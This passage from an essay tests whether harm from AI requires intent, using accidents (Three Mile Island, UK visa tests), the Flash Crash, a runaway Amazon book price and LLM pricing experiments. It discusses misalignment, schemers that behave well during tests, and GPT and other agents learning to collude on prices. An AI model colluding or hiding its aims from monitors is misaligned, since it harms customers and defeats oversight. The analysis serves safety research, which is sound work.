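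The disagreement matters when people ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone say this question makes no sense if any risk can have structural causes. They suggest asking how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing the incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

As an invented example, suppose a test programme has a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian within a year. Better perception software alone would reduce this to 6%, attentive operators alone to 2%, and removing the pressure for quick progress alone to 5%. These measures remove 40%, 80% and 50% of the risk. The total is 170% because a death requires several things to go wrong together, and preventing any one of them may be enough to prevent the death. Removing the pressure for quick progress would therefore halve the risk, but it doesn't follow that half the risk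 is structural and the other half is something else.

Clarke and Whittlestone accept that some risks arise mostly from structural factors, and that someone could define a category that way as long as they admit its edges are vague. A stricter definition might count a risk as structural only if no single actor could greatly reduce it. Shares would then make sense, but two analysts with the same facts about Uber could still give different figures if one treats the company as an actor and the other looks only at its employees.

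Someone testing a checklist can largely avoid this dispute. A harm that nobody intended is a counterexample to the claim that harm requires intent, whether it was an accident, a structural failure or both.

### Three later schemes

Later writers have divided the same ground differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from very capable AI. They group the routes to harm by the kind of safeguard that would help, which depends partly on "which actor, if any, has bad intent". They describe four areas:

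- misuse, in which a user deliberately instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend;
- mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs maintenance;
- structural risks, in which several people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

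The fourth definition includes the single-agent counterfactual. (Dafoe is one of the paper's co-authors.) Shah and colleagues then concentrate on misuse and misalignment, the two areas where they treat someone or something as an adversary. They leave out mistakes because they think these will seldom be severe, and structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to supply. These reasons for limiting a technical programme don't imply that harm requires intent, and Shah and colleagues don't claim that it does.

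They use "knowingly" very broadly. It covers harm from a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and even harm from a model trained to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. Misalignment in their sense therefore covers more than intended harm. If the pump controller lowers the pressure to cut the electricity bill and can predict that the clinic will run out of water, it causes the harm knowingly but doesn't intend it under Ward and colleagues' definition.

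The scheme also leaves out harm that the developer intends. Misuse and misalignment both go against what the developer wants, so building an AI system to hurt people counts as neither. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and don't cover everything.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks into three categories. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The report covers only emerging risks from general-purpose AI, so its short list of systemic risks is not meant to be complete.

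Two features of this classification matter for a checklist. It groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability, so a system that works against its operators is in the same category as one that gets its facts wrong. "Systemic" also differs slightly in meaning from "structural", because the two systemic risks are described by what they would damage, whereas structural risks are defined by their causes. One company acting alone could threaten human autonomy by designing a product that makes millions of people dependent on it, but that risk would not be structural on the single-agent test.

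Critch and Russell (2023) wanted a classification with no gaps. *TASRA* covers only society-wide harm and sorts it with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI, with each "yes" leading to the next question.

| Question | Category if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
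| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization (if yes, state weaponization) |

Every harm fits into a category because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell admit that full coverage guarantees little by itself, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also leave no gaps. Their questions are more useful because they sort harms by accountability, which affects what anyone can do about them. The first category is there in case the others miss something. It covers events such as the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market.

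Of the six categories, only the two kinds of weaponization involve intent to harm. Making intent a condition therefore leaves out the other four, though this count doesn't measure how much harm falls into each.

Another weakness of the tree, which DeepMind's scheme avoids, is that none of its questions is about the AI system's goals. Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that learns to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. Its makers meant no harm, so the result is classed as "worse than expected". A system that deliberately worked against its makers would go in the same category if they had expected it to bring a large and safe benefit.

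### The four conditions in each category

The table below combines these schemes. In it, intent means purpose, and the intent of anyone or anything involved counts. Misalignment has a separate row because the AI system itself may aim at the harm. Known side effects also have a separate row because they fit neither misuse nor accident.

A condition is "undefined" when it presupposes something the case lacks. Capability, for example, presupposes an actor who is trying to do something, and in an accident nobody is trying to cause the harm. Critch and Russell similarly point out that when several systems built for different purposes interact, there may be no such thing as the creator's intent. A safety team cannot tell whether it has blocked a condition that is undefined.

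| Kind of harm | Capability | Access | Intent | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Present, counting the AI as the user's tool | Present | Present, in a person or organisation | Present |
| Known side effect | Present | Present | Absent, unless knowledge counts as intent | Present |
| Accident | Undefined; the cause may even be a lack of skill, as with Uber's perception software | Present | Absent | Present, if it means only that nothing stopped the harm |
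| Misalignment | Present, in the AI system | Present, through whatever people have connected the system to | Present in the system if it aims at the harm; absent if the harm is a side effect | Present |
| Structural risk in which nobody intends harm | Undefined, because no one actor brings about the harm | Undefined, for the same reason | Absent in each actor; undefined for the group | Undefined, because there may be no single act to stop |

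## Testing the list on accidents

Nobody intends an accident, so a single serious one refutes the claim that harm requires intent. Capability is a more awkward item on the list, because removing it as a safeguard can make accidents more likely.

### When less capability means more risk

The waterworks in the earlier example faced two yearly risks to its pumps: an attack by a former contractor (0.003) and a misreading by an AI maintenance system (0.002). Suppose the contractor's coding tool and the maintenance system run on the same model, and its developer filters material on industrial controls out of the training data. This halves the risk from the contractor. But it also leaves the maintenance system with less information about pumps, which we assume doubles its chance of a serious misreading.

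| | Attack by the contractor | Misreading by the maintenance system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| After filtering | 0.0015 | 0.004 | 0.0055 |

Someone using the precondition checklist looks only at the attack column, so they see that risk halve and miss that the town's total risk has risen by a tenth. The numbers are invented, but the conflict is general, because the same skill at handling pumps that helps an attacker do harm also helps a maintenance system avoid it.

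A more capable system isn't always safer, even without attackers, because people give it more to do. If the error rate halves but the utility puts the system in charge of four times as many pumps, the utility should expect twice as many errors. Shah and colleagues note that mistakes can come from a lack of information as well as a lack of capability, and that doctors often pass on important facts by talking to each other. A medical AI that sees only the digital records could therefore reason perfectly and still choose the wrong treatment.

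### The English tests

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes an accident in which people lost their right to live in Britain. Immigrants to the United Kingdom took an English test run by ETS, an international testing organisation. ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings, to catch people who had sent someone else to sit the test. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS ruled a flagged test invalid.

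Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. ETS passed the list of invalid tests to the government, which cancelled visas and began deportations.

Unless nearly everyone was cheating, a flag from this software was very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 test-takers cheated. The software flags 970 people, so even if it catches all 300 cheats, it also flags 670 of the 700 honest people, or 96% of them. The reviewers then rule at least 485 tests invalid. Even if those include every cheat's test, at least 185 belong to honest people. Hoffmann gives no figure for how many people cheated, so the true number could be higher or lower.

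On Hoffmann's account, nobody was aiming to deport honest students. A defender of the four-part list might say that intent was still present, because the government meant to cancel visas and losing a visa is a harm. But the officials were after cheats, and would have had no reason to cancel a student's visa if they had known the student passed honestly.

Capability is just as unhelpful, because the government could already deport people before ETS installed the software. The new element was incapacity, in a program that couldn't reliably tell voices apart and reviewers who didn't correct it. Hoffmann suspects the reviewers were influenced by automation bias (a tendency to trust a machine's output as more objective than it is) and anchoring (a reluctance to move far from the first answer one sees).

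Access and opportunity fit this case better, as long as they can apply to a system that nobody is using as a weapon. The software had access to visa decisions because its flags fed into them, and the government could have demanded other evidence before acting. There was also an opportunity for harm, because the two reviewers didn't stop it. Someone at ETS could have stopped it by looking at the total. Hoffmann notes that biases of this kind are hard to see in single decisions but obvious in a large set. But an analyst using the list to look for someone who intends harm would probably rule out both ETS and the government at the third condition, intent, and never get to these questions.

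### How much of the harm is unintended

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a checklist also needs to know how much it misses. The most direct evidence comes from Hoffmann's study of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in over 200 incidents she and her colleagues had already studied. Those incidents were not randomly selected, so she then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200.

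| Mechanism | What happens | Who aims at the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people | The developer, and usually the user |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm, against the developer's intentions | The user |
| Attack on an AI system | A hacker makes a system misbehave | The attacker |
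| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | Nobody |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising a system miss its errors or go along with them | Nobody |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people put it | Nobody |

AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, involved in 89 of the 200 incidents. Most incidents came from the three unintentional mechanisms. An incident could involve several mechanisms, so the counts add up to more than 200.

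One of the failures involved an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

Integration harm is different, because the operator gets the behaviour it wanted. Starbucks used software to match shifts to the number of customers it expected, and its staff ended up with irregular hours at short notice. A more accurate forecast might have made this worse by prompting more shift changes. So some of the harm that Hoffmann counts as unintentional isn't accidental, and more capability wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

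Hoffmann's figures come from a database that depends on press reports, which favour dramatic stories. She thinks this probably leaves integration harm underrepresented compared with misuse, so the true share of unintended harm may be higher. But she also counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary, because outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions. That pushes the share up, and some of those cases may involve recklessness. The published counts don't show which effect is larger.

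In another 48 incidents, a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one for harm. Somebody intended harm either way, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between intended and unintended harm. But anyone choosing a safeguard needs to know whether to restrict the user or the developer.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Her evidence is that many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. She didn't measure capability or calculate a correlation, so her conclusion is better read as a warning against using capability as the only test. It isn't evidence that very capable models will be safe.

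Other collections are less useful on this point. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classifies 1,480 of them by who or what causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs. It classifies a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one, and puts risks whose sources don't make the intent clear in a third category. It leaves out a further 136 entries because their descriptions had too little information about cause, intent or timing.

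Defining intent by expectation makes known side effects count as intentional. The water manager knew that a clinic would run dry but only wanted a smaller electricity bill. That harm would be intentional here and probably unintentional under Hoffmann's scheme, so the two sets of figures can't safely be compared. The repository also counts how often writers describe a kind of risk, which may have little to do with how often it happens. In 21% of its classified risks, the cause was either unclear or an interaction between people and AI, which shows how hard it can be to find the single actor that a checklist starts from.

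The largest recent study of incidents doesn't record intent. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors. They labelled each incident by the type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose and which organisation provided or deployed the system. Their largest group, "system failures", has 796 incidents, but it can't serve as a count of accidents because it combines errors and security weaknesses with attacks, some of which were meant to cause harm.

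The same study suggests why information about intent is scarce. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. Researchers mostly have to work from news stories, and a reporter may not know what the engineers knew.

### Accidents without a single culprit part

The voice software and the Arkansas algorithm each had a fault that an inspection could have found. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied disasters in which several minor faults combine. He thought two properties make a system prone to these. One is complex interaction, meaning parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning there is too little slack for anyone to step in before trouble spreads. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen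 eventually, even if rarely.

His leading example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979:

1. At about four in the morning, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves in their pipes closed, so no water got through.
2. With less water to carry heat away, pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down, though its fuel went on giving off heat.
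3. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
4. Cooling water escaped through the open valve. Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace it. The operators saw a gauge that seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut the emergency flow.
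5. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. About half of the core eventually melted.

No one intended the accident. The operators had all the access they needed, and they were trying to protect the reactor when they cut the flow. President Carter's commission found that the event would have been minor if they had left the emergency pumps running. Asking what an actor would need to destroy the reactor doesn't identify the panel light or the gauge as a hazard. The light mattered only because the valve had stuck, and the gauge misled people only because water was escaping elsewhere.

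Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could backfire, since each one adds new interactions. The relief valve, for example, was a safety device. He proposed abandoning the worst systems and loosening the coupling in others. At the waterworks, a tank on the hill with six hours' supply for the dialysis clinic would loosen the coupling. The AI controller would be just as likely to drop the pressure, but the staff would have six hours to notice. Read broadly, "opportunity" could cover the tank, because it gives people time to stop the harm, but not many people thinking about saboteurs would see that word and think of a tank.

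"Bound to happen" may be too strong. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. They blocked the leak after about twenty minutes, with the reactor at low power, and no serious damage followed. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. The combination of faults was therefore foreseeable by 1979, and better reporting might have prevented the accident. That is a reason to doubt Perrow's fatalism, but the checklist still falls short because it doesn't cover the missing safeguard, which was a letter to other plants about the valve.

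### The argument from severity

The best argument for leaving accidents off a list is that they seldom become catastrophic. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes on this ground and give four main reasons why severe harm from them should be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

First, where people already have to defend against adversaries, defences built to withstand deliberate attack should be more than enough for an honest error. Second, where error is the main worry, as in heavy industry, testing and other proven precautions have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Third, a few actions by someone with no hostile aim can rarely cause severe harm, so society could simply keep AI out of the settings where they can. American and Chinese leaders, for example, have affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fourth, mistakes come partly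 from a lack of capability, and many people are already working to make AI more capable.

Shah and colleagues use "severe" to mean harm that significantly damages humanity. Three Mile Island falls far short of that, since little radiation escaped, and so do the cancelled visas. They admit that the good record on human mistakes is partly due to setting the bar so high. They also count only short sequences of outputs as mistakes, so their argument doesn't cover disasters that develop slowly. Someone writing a checklist for a hospital or a water company can't rely on their conclusion, because a single death is serious harm for these organisations.

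Even at the largest scale, some of the reasons are stronger than others. The first depends on what a defence restricts. An identity check at the waterworks keeps out strangers, but not the maintenance system, which has permission to be there. A device that blocks every command to drop the pressure below a safe level would stop both. Shah and colleagues recommend such devices, which they call shields, and cite one that kept an AI system for cooling data centres within safe limits.

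Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the second reason holds only if people keep applying the precautions to AI. Competition can weaken these precautions, as it may have at Uber before its fatal crash. The record Shah and colleagues rely on is also a record of human mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might make the same mistake on the same day, which human operators in a thousand plants rarely do.

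Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. An AI system doing scientific research might create a dangerous technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life), without realising the danger. Armed forces might also deploy unreliable AI systems because their rivals are doing so. If either is possible, even severe harm doesn't require intent. The defence then rests on the claim that such accidents are less likely than misuse and misalignment, which is a good reason to spend most of a safety budget on those two.

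### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The claim about likelihood depends partly on how AI systems will go wrong as they improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tried to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong result or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

Their method was to give a model the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two parts:

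> error = bias² + variance
>
> error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, from 0 to 1.

For a coding task with a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the error is the average squared distance from a perfect score of 1.

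| Passes in 100 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

With one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is high when most of the model's failures are on tests that it passes on other attempts. The measure doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do.

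The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question by median length. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

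Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they could reach it reliably.

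Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged. But in the real world, a system often can't take an action thirty times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, a checklist built around intent would be least useful for the failures most typical of advanced systems.

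Critics thought this went well beyond the evidence. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the error is tiny, and it is hard to see why this should reassure anyone about the model's goals. He also complained that the paper largely assumed away deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide their real aims. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the main experiment, which groups questions by the length of reasoning, doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. The comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but an attempt may also run long because it has already gone wrong.

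In replies to RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. They revised it to make clear that they meant only the consistency of errors across attempts. They still held that a wrong goal is less dangerous if the model doesn't pursue it every time. They also said a deceptive schemer would appear in their data as bias, because it would reliably bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of a schemer that has begun to act, but one that behaved perfectly during the tests would make no errors to count as bias.

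Bias isn't the same as misalignment either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry because it never learned the right one is biased in this sense, but its mistake is an ordinary one. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers saw little risk that training had rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Shah and colleagues fear this kind of misalignment, so the experiments give little reason to rank it below accidents.

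Random faults weaken the argument that testing will keep mistakes under control. A tester who tries the right input will find a consistent fault the first time. But a fault that occurs at random once in a thousand attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred tests, and an operator who then runs the system a million times should expect about a thousand failures.

Random faults are also less likely to happen everywhere at once. Suppose a thousand towns use the same AI controller for their water. If it consistently mishandles the date 29 February, all thousand could lose their water on the same day. If it instead has a random one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in each town each day, about one town a day loses its water, and its neighbours can send tankers. Shah and colleagues could therefore still be right that few accidents will be severe, even if inconsistent errors make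 accidents more common than their trust in testing suggests.

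## Testing the list on failures between several AI systems

A thousand towns could lose their water on the same day because their controllers share a fault. Systems that show no fault when tested alone can also cause harm together, because each one reacts to what the others do. This is an emergent multi-agent failure, a harm that none of the systems would cause alone. Someone who applies a precondition checklist to each system separately can clear them all and still miss it.

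### A textbook for $23.7 million

In 2011, a biology lab at Berkeley wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The head of the lab, Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, described how he watched the two new copies and worked out what was happening. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

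> 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268429

By the end of Eisen's second day of watching, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles at this rate give

> $3,536,675.57 × 1.268429⁸ ≈ $23,698,700

which is within $50 of the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From $134.97, the same two rules would take 51 days to get back to the peak.

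Neither rule is foolish by itself. If a rival's price stays at $100, the first rule sets a price of $99.83, the second sets $127.06, and neither price changes again. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, and that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin to cover buying one if a customer ordered it. The prices keep rising only because the two factors multiply to more than 1. Against a rival that charges 0.9983 times its price, any markup above about 0.17% is enough to cause this. A seller that tested its own program against a fixed price would never have seen the problem.

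Both sellers met three of the list's four conditions, since they had the capability, access and opportunity to set an absurd price, but each intended only to sell a book. The harm was trivial because anyone could buy a used copy for $35.54, but the same kind of loop can also occur in markets where people have to trade.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their executive summary, which gives the sequence of events almost second by second.

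Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours.

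High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They avoid holding many contracts at once, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. Trading volume rose, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. But high volume doesn't necessarily mean there are many buyers. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, passing many of them back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the program's rule, it would still sell nine per cent of that volume, or about 2,430 more contracts.

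The price fell 1.7% in those few seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price steadied when it reopened. In the stock market, many firms' automated systems had paused because prices were moving so fast. The pauses were a safety device, but they fit Perrow's worry about such devices because they removed many buyers at once. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

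CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion was briefly lost. Most of it soon came back. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m. An investor whose shares had sold automatically at 40% below their earlier price did not have the sale cancelled, so some losses were permanent.

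Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit." Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The fund company, Waddell & Reed, pointed out in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its sales were only about 1% of the day's E-Mini trading. But those sales were also the largest change in any trader's E-Mini position so far that year.

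The crash might well not have happened if the fund's program had stopped selling below a certain price, so the risk that afternoon was not clearly structural on the single-agent counterfactual. The crash is still a counterexample to the checklist, as long as nobody intended it.

### What one trader's intent explains

In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one plans to cancel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted making at least $12.8 million from a scheme that lasted about five years. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020.

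A defender of the four-part list could say that Sarao is the missing agent with intent. He had a program capable of misleading the market, access to the exchange, a dishonest purpose, and an opportunity on a day when traders were nervous. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports his admission that on 6 May his program kept between $170 million and over $200 million of sell orders in the market, or 20–29% of all the sell orders on display, and contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. He cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

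Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of E-Mini orders to the millisecond. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, because orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They wrote before his guilty plea, and they disagree with the CFTC about how much he moved the market. But they argued that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

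Sarao's intent explains why some of the sell orders were fake, but not why the fund's program ignored prices or why the fast traders passed contracts to one another. He placed thousands of fake orders over several years to create small, temporary price movements that he could trade on, and he didn't need a crash. On the Model Penal Code's scale, he acted purposely towards the traders he deceived. If Aldrich and colleagues are right that he couldn't have foreseen the crash, he probably wasn't even reckless towards it.

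If his orders were a necessary part of the cause, deterring him would have prevented this particular crash, which is a good reason to police spoofing. But that doesn't show that a crash requires someone who intends one. On most trading days, someone in the market is probably trying to cheat, so if any bad intent counts as the intent behind any harm, people using the checklist will nearly always find some.

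### Programs that learn to charge more

In the book spiral, both programs followed fixed rules. Economists have also studied programs that work out their own prices. The usual experiment is a simulated market in which several firms sell similar products and set prices at the same moment, round after round. Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, no firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the firms' combined profit is as high as it can be. A collusion index places the result between them:

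> index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the firms earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist who owned them all.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran such a market with Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and then both prices went back up. Other economists have questioned whether this was real coordination, since programs that stop experimenting too early can also get stuck at high prices. Q-learning also needs very long training,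 which makes it hard to use in a real shop.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention colluding, punishing rivals or avoiding price wars. They ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's.

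They also tested whether the models' notes affected the prices. They rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it forward again. The model then set substantially higher prices. In a 2026 version of the paper, they report that their main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

Those experiments mostly used copies of one model, whereas competing shops may buy software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets of four firms using cheap models from four providers, in eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table below shows the results over the last 50 rounds when all four firms used the same model. The final column covers that model's notes in every market it took part in.

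| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 | Rounds in which its notes mention collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | 23% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 34% |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | 0.1% |

The GPT markets look the least collusive but were the worst for customers. Prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying and profits fell. The GPT agents mostly tried to stay near their rivals' prices, so the market followed whichever firm had moved last, much as it did with the two booksellers. The agents almost never wrote about collusion, so a safety team that searched their notes for bad intentions would have passed GPT, which produced the highest prices, and worried most about DeepSeek, which produced the lowest.

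Testing one model at a time may also be a poor guide to how a mixture behaves. Markets split between Gemini and Claude scored 0.92, higher than markets with either model alone, while markets with one firm of each kind scored 0.02. These results need replicating, because none of the mixing effects stays statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures. The effect on stability is clearer. At least 14 of 20 runs settled in every combination without GPT, compared with at most 5 of 20 in any combination with it.

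Lee describes two other studies relevant to safeguards. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The data can't show what the programs were doing, but the pattern is what one would expect from an emergent failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that telling language models in a simulated market not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

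### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between AI systems into three kinds, based on whether the systems have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all gain from it. In collusion, systems cooperate when people want them to compete or to check one another.

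| Kind of failure | Waterworks example | Does any system intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two controllers both open a valve when the pressure drops, and together they burst a pipe | No |
| Conflict | Two towns' controllers each drain a shared reservoir before the other can | Sometimes |
| Collusion | Two controllers that should check each other learn to approve each other's faulty readings | Sometimes |

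Miscoordination is the clearest counterexample to the checklist, because the harm defeats the goal that the systems share. Conflict only sometimes involves intent to harm. A military system that strikes a rival intends harm, but a controller may drain a reservoir only to supply its own town, leaving another town short of water as a side effect.

Collusion is harder to classify. Suppose that all four firms in Lee's market charge the monopoly price and each earns 0.20 a round. If one of them cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 as long as the others don't react. Now assume that they do react, and that from the next round everyone earns the competitive profit of 0.08. Over ten rounds, the firm's choices are worth:

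| | Keep the price at 2.05 | Cut the price to 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals react to a cut | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Rivals' high prices guaranteed | 2.0 | 3.4 |

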